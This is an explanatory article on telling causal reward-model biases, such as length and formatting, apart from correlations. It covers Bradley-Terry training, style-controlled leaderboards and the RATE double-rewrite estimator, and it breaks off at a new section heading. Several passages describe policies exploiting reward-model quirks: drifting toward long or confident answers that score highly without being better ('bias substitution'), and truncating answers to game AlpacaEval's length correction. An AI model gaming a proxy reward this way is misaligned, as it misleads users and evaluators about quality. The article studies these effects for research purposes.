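# What evidence shows that a reward model's bias is causal and can be removed

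## What is a reward model, and what is claimed when it is called biased?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number, called the reward, representing how good the response is. Developers build one when they want better answers from a language model but cannot write down a rule for what makes an answer better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic process. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preferences between pairs of responses, from people or another AI system, and fit a reward model to those preferences. Finally, they train the language model, now called the policy, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

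The reward is a proxy for quality, and it can rise with features that have little to do with quality. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) argued in *A Long Way to Go* that length is one such feature, and later work has added bold text, exclamation marks, confident wording and agreement with the user. Researchers call such a tendency a bias of the reward model, but they use the word for several different claims, and evidence for one claim often does not support another.

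### From preferences to a score

Each training record holds a prompt, two responses to it, and a label for the response that a judge preferred. The judge gives no score, so training has to recover scores from choices. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every item a hidden strength p above zero and sets the chance that item 1 beats item 2 at p1 / (p1 + p2). If one writes each strength as e^r, where r can be any number, and divides top and bottom by the strength of item 1, the result is

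P(y1 preferred to y2) = σ(r(y1) − r(y2)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here y1 and y2 are two responses to the same prompt, r is the reward, and the function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. If the rewards are equal, the probability that y1 is preferred is 50 per cent. It rises to 73 per cent if y1's reward is higher by 1, and to 95 per cent if it is higher by 3. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). The loss is 0.13 when the chosen response is ahead by 2 and 2.13 when it is behind by 2, so pairs that the network still ranks wrongly drive most of the adjustment.

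The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so a reward of 3 means nothing by itself. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that shifting all rewards by any amount that depends only on the prompt would fit the data equally well. Comparing the reward for a long answer to one question with the reward for a short answer to another is therefore risky, because part of the difference may come from a shift that training did not determine.

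The labels also don't include the judges' reasons. Suppose judges chose the longer of two answers because it was more complete. A network that checks for completeness will fit those choices, but a network that counts words will also fit them to some extent.

As for the network itself, developers usually start from a trained language model and replace the part that predicts the next word with a small linear layer, the reward head. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) and Lambert describe the same arrangement. The network takes in prompt and response as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector for each token, layer after layer. The head uses only the last layer's vector at the final token. This is the last hidden state, h, and the reward is

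r = w·h + b,

where w is a learned vector of the same size as h and b is a single learned number. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for looking inside reward models, builds every tool around w; in one of the models that the library handles, h and w have 4,096 entries each. (Machine learning, confusingly, calls b a "bias term". It has nothing to do with length bias, and it cancels as soon as one compares two responses.) What remains of the comparison is w·(h1 − h2). A feature of the text can change which response wins only if it moves h along w. If it moves h at right angles to w, the score stays where it was.

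### How the score reaches the policy

In reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left alone, this would carry the policy a long way from the language model where training started, the reference policy. Developers therefore subtract a penalty and maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is a prompt, y is a response drawn from the policy π, and E is an average. The KL divergence is zero when π and the reference policy π_ref give the same probabilities and grows as they part. The number β sets the price of moving. This problem has a known exact solution, from which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, begin their analysis: the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β).

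Under this formula, a small bias in the reward can have a large effect on the policy. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy, but one has a reward 0.5 higher, perhaps only because it is longer. In the Bradley-Terry model, that is a mild preference of about 62 to 38. With β at 0.1, the best policy produces the higher-scoring response e^5, or about 148, times as often as the other. Real training moves the policy toward that solution but does not fully reach it.

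Best-of-N selection is a simpler method that samples N responses to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest reward. Lambert stresses that this leaves the underlying language model unchanged. The result depends only on the order of the scores, whereas reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gaps between them. If two reward models rank every pair of responses identically, best-of-N selection gives the same result with either one, but Lamparth and colleagues note that reinforcement learning can produce different policies.

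### One question, two answers

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives an example that can also illustrate the other terms. Someone asks why leaves change colour in autumn. Answer A opens with "Sure!", runs to several paragraphs with phrases in bold, and attributes the red and purple to a nonexistent "autumn hormone". Answer B explains in two sentences that plants stop making chlorophyll as the days shorten, and that other pigments show as the green fades. Suppose a reward model scores A above B.

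Length, bold text and the cheerful opening are surface features, meaning properties of a response's form or manner. Measuring a surface feature requires a rule that turns a response into a number, such as a count of characters or bold markers. Content is what the response tells the reader, including whether it is correct, relevant and complete. A and B differ in both surface features and content, so the gap between their scores could come from the length, the bold text, the exclamation mark, or even the mention of the hormone, if the network scores specific-sounding detail highly.

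A reward model is biased when a feature affects the reward in a way that departs from a stated standard. Shinoda and colleagues define length bias as giving long responses high scores regardless of how helpful they are. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower standard for school mathematics problems, which is that length should not affect the reward when correctness stays the same. Neither definition counts every effect of length as an error. Singhal and colleagues allow that rewarding length may be legitimate, since a longer answer may be more informative.

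This overlap between length and informativeness also makes completeness a likely confounder, meaning something that varies with the feature and itself affects the reward. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar remark that complete answers are rarely concise. A reward model that responded only to completeness would still give long answers higher scores in most collections of answers.

Ruling out a confounder requires an intervention, which is a deliberate change to one thing that leaves the rest as it was. Researchers can intervene on the text or inside the network. In the text, an editor could lengthen answer B to match A, keeping the same facts in the same order and adding no bold text or greeting. B and the longer version, B-long, are a counterfactual pair, two versions of a response meant to differ in a single feature. Inside the network, a researcher can perform an ablation, which means removing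 an internal component, or holding it at a fixed value such as zero or its median over many responses, and measuring how the score changes. The component may be a single neuron or a direction, which is a line in the space of activations along which some property varies.

### The effect of length, defined

Statisticians define a causal effect by comparing two outcomes for the same individual. The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) introduces the idea with Zeus, who receives a heart transplant and dies five days later, but would have lived without it. These are his two potential outcomes, and the transplant has an effect on him because they differ. Since only one of the two happens, researchers usually estimate the average effect over a population instead.

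Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, carry this definition over to reward models. Let W be 1 if a response is long and 0 if it is short. For a prompt X, let Y(1) be the response in its long form and Y(0) the same response in its short form, alike in every other respect. The average treatment effect of length on the reward R is

ATE = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))].

In words: take each prompt and response, score the long version, subtract the score of the short version, and average the differences.

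A reward model is in one way easier to study than Zeus, because anyone with access to the network can score both B and B-long, while nobody can repeat Zeus's week. But a dataset contains only B, so somebody has to write B-long, and the estimate will be no better than that text.

The definition also leaves open how the attribute is changed. A response can be made longer with repetition, examples, or extra explanation, and there is no reason to expect these to have the same effect. *Causal Inference* discusses the same difficulty for surgery. If one surgeon would save Zeus and another would kill him, "the effect of a transplant" on him is not well defined until we specify who operates. For text, the instruction to the rewriter specifies how to make the change. Reber and colleagues observe that changing the instruction changes which attribute the rewrite alters.

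An average effect can be zero even when individual effects are not. In the textbook's table of Zeus's family, half of the twenty members would die with a transplant and half would die without one, so the average effect is zero, but the transplant would kill six members and save six others. Length might likewise raise a reward model's scores for essays and lower its scores for answers to arithmetic problems, with no average effect over a mixture of the two. An average treatment effect is therefore specific to a population of prompts and responses.

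### Four claims in one phrase

With these terms in place, the statement that a reward model "has a length bias" can mean any of the following.

1. The correlation claim: in some collection of responses, the longer ones receive higher rewards.
2. The effect claim: making a response longer raises its reward.
3. The component claim: a particular part of the network carries that rise.
4. The removal claim: deleting that part yields a better reward and a better policy.

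The correlation claim is easy to check by scoring many responses and comparing the average for the long ones with the average for the short ones, E[R | W = 1] − E[R | W = 0]. This looks much like the average treatment effect, but here the long and short responses also differ in content. Reber and colleagues point out that the gap can be large even if the reward model is completely insensitive to the feature. The correlation can also vanish when length has a real effect, if a confounder offsets it. Testing the effect claim therefore requires pairs like B and B-long, in which somebody has changed the length and kept the content.

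Such pairs do not show how the network produces the score. If B-long scores higher than B, the increase might come from one direction that tracks length, from hundreds of neurons that each add a little, or from several redundant parts, so that deleting any one of them changes nothing. Finding a component whose activity rises with length does not show which of these explanations is right. In the last hidden state, a direction perpendicular to w could track length perfectly without affecting the score.

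Even a component whose output points along w needs a further test. Because h is the sum of the outputs of the network's layers, the reward splits exactly into a contribution from each layer. Nadaf warns that a component's contribution differs from the effect of ablating it, since later layers depend on the outputs of earlier ones and other pathways may compensate. Testing the component claim therefore requires intervening inside the network and measuring the change in the gap between B-long and B. An ablation that lowers both scores by the same amount leaves the effect of length unchanged.

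Shinoda and colleagues describe this as mediation. They treat a set of neurons as a mediator, something through which a response affects its reward, and compare two responses first with the neurons free to vary and then with them held at fixed values. Comparing B-long with B this way measures how much of the effect of length runs through those neurons, whereas comparing A with B still mixes length with the invented hormone. A researcher can also copy a component's activity from one run into the other. The component is necessary for the effect if copying its activity from B into the run on B-long removes the extra reward, and sufficient if copying its activity from B-long into the run on B produces the extra reward.

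None of this shows that the component is safe to delete. The neurons that encode length may also encode completeness. If so, ablating them would close the gap between B-long and B but also lower the scores of answers that are longer because they cover more. This would be an overcorrection, which removes useful signal along with the bias or reverses the bias so that short, thin answers score higher. Supporting the first half of the removal claim requires judging the corrected reward against the chosen standard on a broad set of responses, including cases where the longer answer is better.

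The second half concerns the policy, and a fixed test set is not enough to test it. Lamparth and colleagues distinguish the audit distribution, the prompts and responses on which researchers test a reward model, from the responses that a policy produces after training on that model. Many corrections estimate how strongly reward is associated with length on the audit distribution and subtract that amount. In the simplest version, the remaining association on that distribution is zero by construction, so a test there will not find one. Because the subtraction removes the association regardless of its cause, it may also leave the causal effect of length too large or too small. Training then moves the policy towards whatever still scores highly. If length no longer raises the reward, the policy might adopt a confident tone instead, an outcome that the same paper calls bias substitution. Evidence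 for a better policy has to come from responses produced by a policy trained on the corrected reward, or selected with that reward by best-of-N, and judged by a different measure of quality.

A developer can also remove a bias without locating it in the network, for example by subtracting a length penalty from the reward. If the policy improves, the penalty works as a remedy for length bias, but the developer still doesn't know whether any single component was responsible for the bias.

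## Why is a correlation between a surface feature and reward not enough?

The easiest test for length bias is to take responses that the reward model has already scored and subtract the average reward of the short ones (W = 0) from that of the long ones (W = 1). Reber and colleagues call this the naive method, so we can call the difference the naive gap. The method requires no new text and no access to the network's internals.

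To see what the gap contains, write R(1) and R(0) for the rewards of the same response in its long and short forms. With unlimited data, the naive gap settles at

E[R | W = 1] − E[R | W = 0] = E[R(1) − R(0) | W = 1] + (E[R(0) | W = 1] − E[R(0) | W = 0]).

The first term on the right is the average effect of length on the long responses. The bracket compares how the two groups would score if every response were in its short form, so it captures every difference between them other than length. Reber and colleagues imagine a dataset in which negative responses also tend to have typos and sloppy formatting. A naive estimate of the effect of sentiment would then include the effect of typos on the reward, and a larger dataset would only measure this combined effect more precisely.

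### Two points per fact

Suppose a reward model gives 2 points for each correct fact, and length plays no part in the score. Someone tests it on 600 answers:

| | Answers with 4 facts (reward 8) | Answers with 1 fact (reward 2) | Average facts | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 200 | 100 | 3 | 6 |
| Short | 100 | 200 | 2 | 4 |

The naive reward gap between long and short answers is 2 points, although adding words to any of these answers would not change its reward. The bracketed term accounts for the whole gap. If the tester compares only answers with the same number of facts, the gap disappears. Long and short answers both average 8 when they contain four facts and 2 when they contain one.

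That worked because the tester knew the number of facts. Suppose instead that whoever counts the facts puts one answer in five in the wrong group, equally often for long and short answers. The supposed four-fact group now holds 180 long answers, 160 of which belong there, with an average reward of 7.33. It also holds 120 short answers, 80 of which belong there, with an average reward of 6. That is a gap of 1.33 points, and the supposed one-fact group shows the same gap. Even if only one answer in ten is misplaced, the gap is 0.78. So a judge of content can leave an apparent length effect behind even if it makes errors equally often on long and short answers.

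Real reward models are harder to test than this one, because nobody has a list of the content properties to which they respond.

### Pooling over prompts

Some of the trouble comes from the questions and not the answers. Here are six answers to two prompts:

| Prompt | Length in words | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Work out a sum | 10, 20, 30 | 3, 2, 1 |
| Explain how vaccines work | 110, 120, 130 | 8, 7, 6 |

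Within each prompt, reward falls by one point for every ten extra words, and the correlation between length and reward is −1. When the six answers are pooled, the correlation is +0.89, and answers above 100 words score 5 points higher on average than those below. At least one real reward model shows this reversal, where the pooled correlation is positive but the model penalizes verbosity in controlled pairs.

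The pooled figure is also arbitrary, unlike the within-prompt figure. Subtracting 5 from every reward for the vaccine prompt changes the pooled correlation from +0.89 to −0.16. Training leaves this kind of shift undetermined, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar noted, and the shift doesn't affect the policy. Best-of-N only compares answers to the same prompt, and a constant added to all the rewards for one prompt cancels out of the formula for the best policy. Correlations within prompts are therefore the relevant ones for judging what a policy will learn.

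Even these can conceal a good deal once one averages them. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where people put a question to two anonymous models and choose the better answer. Over all the votes, one standard deviation more code blocks than the rival answer went with 0.8 per cent higher odds of winning, which is indistinguishable from zero. For coding requests the figure was +13.1 per cent, and for writing requests −6.1 per cent. (A keyword rule sorted the requests, and about a third fitted no category, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.)

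### What comes with length

The best-known early evidence of length bias comes from comparing answers to the same prompt. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues trained reward models on three datasets, sampled eight answers to each prompt, and correlated length with reward within each set. The average correlation was 0.72 for general question answering, 0.55 for technical questions and 0.67 for dialogue. Differences between prompts cannot explain these correlations, but the longest of eight answers may well be the most complete, so the reward models could be responding to content rather than length.

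They also asked how much of the gain in reward from reinforcement learning was due to length. They sorted answers from before and after training into buckets 20 tokens wide and measured the gain inside each bucket. Gains within buckets made up only 2 per cent of the total for general question answering, 27 per cent for dialogue and 53 per cent for technical questions. The rest came from a shift towards longer answers. This doesn't show that length itself caused the rest of the gain, because longer answers also have more content. In general question answering, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230, and what the policy wrote in the extra 130 tokens may have raised the reward.

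Singhal and colleagues also trained a policy with the learned reward replaced by a formula that scored only closeness to a target length. Simulated annotators, which were language models prompted to choose between answers, preferred this policy to the starting model 56 per cent of the time on general questions and 64 per cent in dialogue. For a policy trained on the learned reward, the figures were 58 and 63 per cent. However, taking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48 per cent of the time on general questions and 52 per cent in dialogue, even though those answers were longer than the length-trained policy's. Training for length had evidently changed something besides length, so the similar win rates of the two policies don't prove that the learned reward contributed little beyond length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty, by discouraging repetitive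 padding, pushed the policy towards more descriptive answers.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, proposed splitting an answer's quality into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers matters such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity, and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, estimated with conditional entropy, and it tends to grow with length. They tested the split using GPT-4 as a judge that read two answers and picked one. Pasting the same answer three times over tripled its length but added no information, and its win rate against the original fell below 50 per cent. Asking for detailed answers raised the win rate to 65.8 per cent, and asking for concise ones cut it to 16.0 per cent.

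The pasting test changed desirability along with length. An answer that repeats itself three times is strange, and Hu and colleagues themselves attribute its losses to damaged consistency. Their formula adds the two parts together, which is also an assumption. Still, the results make it hard to believe that this judge rewarded length itself.

In the same paper, Hu and colleagues then used ten reward models to score GPT-4's concise, ordinary and detailed answers. All ten ranked detailed above ordinary and ordinary above concise, which they present as length bias in the reward models. But they also say that the detailed answers carry more information, so a reward model that scored only information would produce the same ranking. This comparison is another example of the naive gap, which the paper's main argument gives reason to distrust.

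### Adjusting by regression

Comparing answers with equal numbers of facts becomes impractical when there are a dozen properties to match. Regression is the usual substitute. For a reward model one could fit

R = α_x + γ · length + δ · facts + error,

where α_x is a separate constant for each prompt. On the 600 answers above, with correct fact counts, the fit gives δ = 2 and γ = 0, which is right.

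The most prominent uses of this technique correct comparisons between language models, where the outcome is a vote and not a reward. Chatbot Arena, which now goes by the name Arena, ranks models by visitors' votes between pairs of anonymous answers, using the Bradley-Terry model with one strength β for each language model. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced "style control", which adds terms for the style of the two answers:

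P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁Δ₁ + … + γ₄Δ₄).

The four Δs are differences in length and in the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. Each is divided by the two answers' total, so 20 words against 40 counts as a large difference and 500 against 520 as a small one. After the fit, the ranking uses only the βs. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place, and Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249. The coefficient for lists was 0.031, but it was 0.111 when LMSYS left length out, so most of the apparent effect of lists was shared with length. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), which uses the method for its own ratings, the style-controlled ranking has been Arena's default view since May 2025.

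AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark of 805 instructions on which a GPT-4 judge compares each model's answers with those of a baseline model, has a similar correction. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) fits the judge's preferences with terms for the model's identity, the difference in length, and the difficulty of the instruction. The length term flattens out for large differences. The paper then sets the length term to zero and recomputes the win rate, to estimate what it would be if both answers had the same length. Before the correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged from 22.9 to 64.3 per cent depending on whether it was told to be concise or verbose. Afterwards, it ranged from 41.9 to 51.6 per cent. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

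Those results are useful for a leaderboard, but reading γ as the causal effect of length requires four further conditions. First, nothing outside the formula that affects the outcome may vary with length. Second, long and short answers must both exist at each level of content. Third, if one wants the whole effect of length, the other variables in the formula must not be consequences of length. Fourth, the formula must have the right shape. A single coefficient cannot show, for example, that in the French votes a standard deviation of extra length went with 44.6 per cent higher odds of winning among shorter answers but only 6.3 per cent higher odds among longer ones.

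### Content that nobody measured

In an example from LMSYS, a worked explanation makes the answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. The regression has no variable for the explanation, so it attributes the explanation's benefit to length. Arena gave the same warning about a later control for positive sentiment, which may correlate with answer quality.

In the French study, the estimated association between bold text and winning depended on which other variables the regression included. When bold text was the only formatting feature, it was associated with 27.0 per cent higher odds of winning. Adding the other formatting features lowered this to 19.0 per cent, and adding length and language measures, on a slightly smaller set of votes, lowered it to 11.0 per cent. That last figure would have been 29.1 per cent if the regression had not controlled for the identity of the models.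 The regression doesn't measure whether an answer is correct, so controlling for correctness could lower the estimate further.

Zilinskas and colleagues accept that two explanations fit their results. Readers may like bold text for itself, in which case adjusting the ranking for formatting removes a bias. Or better models may also structure their answers more clearly, in which case the adjustment removes evidence of quality. If it removed mostly bias, the adjusted ranking should agree better than the raw one with benchmarks that don't depend on votes. It agreed slightly worse on all seven benchmarks they checked, but none of the differences was statistically clear, so the comparison doesn't support either ranking over the other.

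It is also hard to decide which variables count as style. *MedArena* (2026), which ranks models by clinicians' votes, runs the same kind of regression, which it calls a "confounder analysis", and counts the presence of citations as a style variable, but a doctor may have good reasons to prefer an answer with citations. LMSYS concedes that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation.

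For length there is a rough way to check the regression's prediction. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write reference answers in five ranges of length and compared each test answer with a reference from its own range. The judge then really did see answers of similar length, and one can set its verdicts beside the win rates that the AlpacaEval correction predicts for equal lengths:

| GPT-4's instructions | Raw win rate | Regression's prediction at equal length | Win rate against references of similar length |
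|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 16.0 | 35.2 | 28.4 |
| Be detailed | 65.8 | 54.1 | 55.4 |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 70.2 | 49.4 | 57.8 |

The regression does well on the second row. On the third, it removes an advantage that persists when the lengths match. Human judges in the same study also preferred those answers to references of similar length 58.9 per cent of the time. The references are different texts from the benchmark's baseline answers, which may explain some of the discrepancy. But we would expect this pattern if the instruction improved the answers' content as well as making them longer, and the regression attributed both effects to length.

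### Too few comparable answers

Matching answers on more of their content could reduce confounding, but it also leaves fewer pairs that differ in length, and none if the answers must match on every word. This limits matching even for reward models, where it looks more promising than for human votes. A reward depends only on the text of the prompt and response, so every confounder is somewhere in that text.

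Kobalczyk and van der Schaar built preference labels from two properties, truthfulness and instruction-following, and trained reward models on datasets in which the two were correlated to different degrees. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new pairs similar to the training data fell only from 69.3 to 67.6 per cent. On pairs where the two properties diverged, it fell from 64.5 to 57.8 per cent. When few examples separate two properties, a reward model cannot reliably learn how much each contributes to the preference, and accuracy on an ordinary test set barely reflects the failure. The correlation between truthfulness and instruction-following is 0.63 in the full dataset they drew on.

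The 2 per cent figure from Singhal and colleagues has this weakness. Reinforcement learning had lengthened the answers so much that few buckets held answers from both before and after training. When they raised the KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the share of the gain inside buckets was 15 per cent. (The total gain was also much smaller, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.)

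A regression extrapolates where comparable answers are missing, and people can exploit that. Dubois and colleagues cut nearly all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, sparing only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate of the resulting set was 3.7 per cent. A plain length correction raised it to 25.9 per cent, because the only full-length answers left were winners and the regression therefore attributed the other answers' losses to their length. Penalising large length coefficients reduced the corrected rate to 12.2 per cent. An alternative method, which averages the win rates for answers longer and shorter than the baseline's, was much easier to exploit, with a gain of about 41 points from the same trick.

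### Adjusting for a consequence

Suppose we want to know whether bullet points raise the reward, and putting an answer into bullets adds 40 words of headings and repeated phrases. If we adjust for length, we compare a 200-word bulleted answer with a 200-word plain one, which has 40 more words available for substance. This difference in content will make the estimated effect of bullets too low. The adjustment also removes any effect that bullets have by making the answer longer.

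Whether adjusting for a mediator is a mistake depends on the question. Dubois and colleagues treat length as a mediator between the choice of model and the judge's preference, and they deliberately remove its effect to compare models at equal length. Likewise, a researcher who wants the effect of length with content fixed should adjust for the number of facts. That adjustment would be a mistake when measuring how the reward changes if a policy is told to write more, because the instruction also produces extra facts.

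*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (Han, 2026) shows the problem in real data. Han trained a language model to write short, plain Korean answers and found that it included standard warnings to investors unprompted about 22 percentage points less often. The median answer also shrank from at least 1,329 characters to 152. When Han regressed warnings on training and controlled for the logarithm of length, the estimated effect of training changed sign. Han rejected this estimate because training had itself changed the length, and instead instructed both the original and the trained model to write answers of 100, 200, 400 or 800 characters. The gap in warnings was indistinguishable from zero at the two shorter targets and 3 to 5 points at the two longer ones, so most of the original 22-point gap was associated with length, but the sign did not reverse.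 Han could not confirm afterwards which version of the model had produced each set of answers about investments, so the sizes of these gaps are less certain than the case for setting length by instruction.

Zilinskas and colleagues reach a similar view of formatting, and conclude that only an experiment that varies presentation while holding content fixed can separate their two explanations. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, give a reason why searching through existing answers can't replace such an experiment. Content and length vary together in natural text, so a long answer and a short one usually differ in content too.

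## Can rewriting a response isolate the effect of one feature?

Such an experiment requires someone to write B-long, a version of answer B that is longer but otherwise the same. Testing a reward model can take tens of thousands of these edits, so researchers use a language model to make them. Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make each answer longer or shorter "but change *nothing* else".

GPT-4o changes other features of a response even when asked to change only one. In one example, it was asked to make a film review start with a consonant. The review was full of typos and began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr". GPT-4o changed the opening to "Great to see some of my favorite stars" and corrected the spelling throughout, and the reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Anyone who compared the two versions would conclude that starting with a vowel lowers a review's reward by 2 points,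 even though the spelling also changed.

Suppose that GPT-4o's polishing raises the reward by p and that the true effect of length is τ. Lengthening a short answer then raises the reward by τ + p, while shortening a long one lowers it by τ − p. If half the answers are long and polishing raises the reward equally in both halves, the errors from polishing cancel in the average. They don't cancel if polishing raises the reward more in one group than in the other. For example, if only the reviews that start with a vowel contain typos, p might be 2 for them and 0 for the rest. If the two groups are the same size and starting with a vowel has no true effect, the estimated effect would be −1.

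*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes perfect counterfactuals for text as intractable and uses a language model to approximate them. Reber and colleagues accept the same limit but try to correct for it.

### Rewriting twice

Their method is called RATE, for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator. For a long original, it works like this:

1. GPT-4o shortens the response.
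2. GPT-4o lengthens the shortened version.
3. The reward model scores both new versions, and the estimate is the long one's reward minus the short one's.

For a short original, GPT-4o lengthens first and shortens second. The original's own reward plays no part. If Re(y, w) stands for the result of rewriting y so that the feature W takes the value w, the estimate for one response is

δ = R(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(x, Re(y, 0)) if the original is long (W = 1),

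δ = R(x, Re(y, 1)) − R(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) if the original is short (W = 0).

The average of δ over all responses estimates the average treatment effect. Separate averages over the long originals and the short ones can differ a good deal, because cutting a rambling answer and expanding a terse one are different changes.

The second rewrite helps because both compared texts have passed through GPT-4o, so both have corrected spelling. When GPT-4o rewrote the film review to start with a vowel again, the reward stayed at −5.6, so the estimated effect of the vowel was zero.

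The table shows that review and two other examples from the same paper. The numbers in the first row come from a different reward model than the others, so numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Original | Original's reward | After one rewrite | After rewriting back | Estimate from one rewrite | RATE's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelt review that starts with a vowel | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −2.0 | 0 |
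| Short answer about stretching | 0.113 | 0.127 | 0.138 | +0.013 | −0.011 |
| Helpful list of five songs | 0.102 | 0.059 | 0.068 | +0.043 | +0.009 |

The answer in the second row explains why shaking your limbs after a stretch feels good. GPT-4o expanded it from about 70 words to about 117, mostly by repeating points, and then cut it to about 56. A single rewrite suggests that the reward model favours the longer version, while RATE suggests the opposite. The last version is also the crispest of the three, so even here more than length changed.

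### When the errors do not cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. They divide a response's other features into those that rewriting never changes (Z), such as topic, and those that it may change (ξ), such as spelling.

The first assumption is that the alterations to ξ do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. GPT-4o may fix typos always or only sometimes, as long as it is equally likely to fix them when lengthening and when shortening. The second is that the reward splits into two parts that add together:

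R = R₁(X, W, Z) + R₂(X, ξ).

Under these assumptions, R₂ has the same average in both rewritten versions, so it cancels out of the difference. This leaves R₁(X, 1, Z) − R₁(X, 0, Z), which is also the effect of W on the original response. Reber and colleagues present the assumptions as sufficient conditions to show that the method can work. They do not argue that the assumptions always hold.

The first assumption would fail if GPT-4o added a friendly closing line whenever it lengthened an answer and never when it shortened one. If the reward model gave 0.5 points for that line, RATE would estimate a length effect of 0.5 even if length had no effect. A third or fourth rewrite would not help, because the line would still appear in every lengthened answer and in no shortened one.

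The list of songs in the table shows a similar problem in real data. GPT-4o was told to make the answer less helpful, and it replaced the five titles with "Here are some songs from the 2000s." It was then told to make the new version more helpful, and it wrote a cheerier introduction but still named no songs. The errors could depend on the direction of the rewrite, or the second rewrite could simply have failed to restore helpfulness. Either way, 0.009 is too low an estimate of how much more reward the model gives a helpful answer than an unhelpful one.

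A rewrite can also introduce an error that the second rewrite reverses along with the feature. When GPT-4o rewrote a description of a criminal justice degree to make it negative, it changed what the degree is "able to" provide to what it is "unable to" provide. The reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then returned to 0.109 when GPT-4o made the text positive again. RATE counts the 0.070 difference between the two rewrites as the effect of sentiment, but the negative version was also false, which may explain part of the difference.

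The second assumption fails only if features interact in their effect on the reward. Suppose that bold text adds 1 point to long answers and nothing to short ones, that the original answers contain no bold text, and that GPT-4o always adds some when it rewrites. Changing the length of an original answer would not change its reward, but RATE compares a long answer with bold text to a short answer with bold text, so it estimates an effect of 1 point. That estimate is correct for answers that look like GPT-4o's rewrites but wrong for the originals.

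### Tests with a known answer

Nobody knows the true effect of length on a real reward model, so Reber and colleagues tested cases where they could predict the answer. They planted typos in IMDB film reviews that start with a vowel, increasing the share of words with typos each time. They then estimated how much starting with a vowel changes the score from FsfairX, an open reward model. The true effect should be about zero. As the typos increased, the naive estimate and the estimate from one rewrite both became more negative, while the RATE estimate stayed near zero.

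The second test replaced the reward model with a classifier that scores how positive a text is. Length should make little difference to these scores. Reber and colleagues selected reviews so that length became more correlated with positivity in steps, with the share of long reviews rising from 50 to 100 per cent among positive reviews and falling from 50 per cent to zero among negative ones. The naive estimate of length's effect followed this correlation closely. Both rewriting methods gave estimates near zero, although the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards and RATE's did not.

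The right answer in both tests is about zero, so a method that underestimates every effect would also pass them. To partly address this, a third test by Reber and colleagues measured the effect of helpfulness on another reward model, ArmoRM, where they expected a positive effect. They made helpfulness increasingly correlated with complexity in the data. The naive estimate grew with the correlation, while RATE's estimate changed much less. But the true size of the effect was unknown. The tests are therefore good evidence that correlations in the dataset do not distort RATE's estimates, and weaker evidence that RATE measures the size of an effect accurately.

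### How much of length bias survives

Reber and colleagues then applied the naive method and RATE to several leading reward models. The naive estimates were much larger than RATE's for length, complexity and helpfulness, but smaller for sentiment. They suggest that length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation.

The company NCSOFT built a reward model to correct several reported biases of FsfairX, including length bias. According to RATE, the improvement on length is smaller than naive estimates suggest, and the newer model may penalise complexity as a side effect. A developer who relied on the naive estimates could miss this new penalty.

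The paper lists ArmoRM's rewards for eight randomly chosen answers that GPT-4o made longer or shorter. The longer version scores higher in all eight comparisons between an original and its first rewrite, by an average of 0.019. When the two rewrites are compared instead, as in RATE, the longer version scores higher in five of eight, and its average advantage is 0.002. Eight answers are too few to establish the size of the effect, but most of the apparent advantage of length in this sample disappears when both texts are rewrites.

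Some of the gap between the naive estimates and RATE's may come from the size of the length differences they measure. The naive method compares existing long and short answers, which may differ by hundreds of words. GPT-4o's edits can be much smaller. For example, it added only about 46 words to the stretching answer. A smaller change in length should produce a smaller effect.

Shortening an answer can also remove facts that lengthening it can't restore. Four of the eight answers began long, and all four lost reward when GPT-4o shortened them. Two of them, one about baseball and cricket and one about the website Digg, lost a little more when GPT-4o lengthened them again, as one would expect if the first edit cut substance and the second added padding. The other two gained reward when lengthened and ended with slightly more than they started with. When the lost facts aren't restored, RATE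 comes close to comparing a wordy and a brief version of the same facts. This is the right comparison for deciding whether length itself raises the reward, but it is little help in predicting what happens when a policy learns to write more, since the policy may add facts as well as words.

### Searching for biases with three editors

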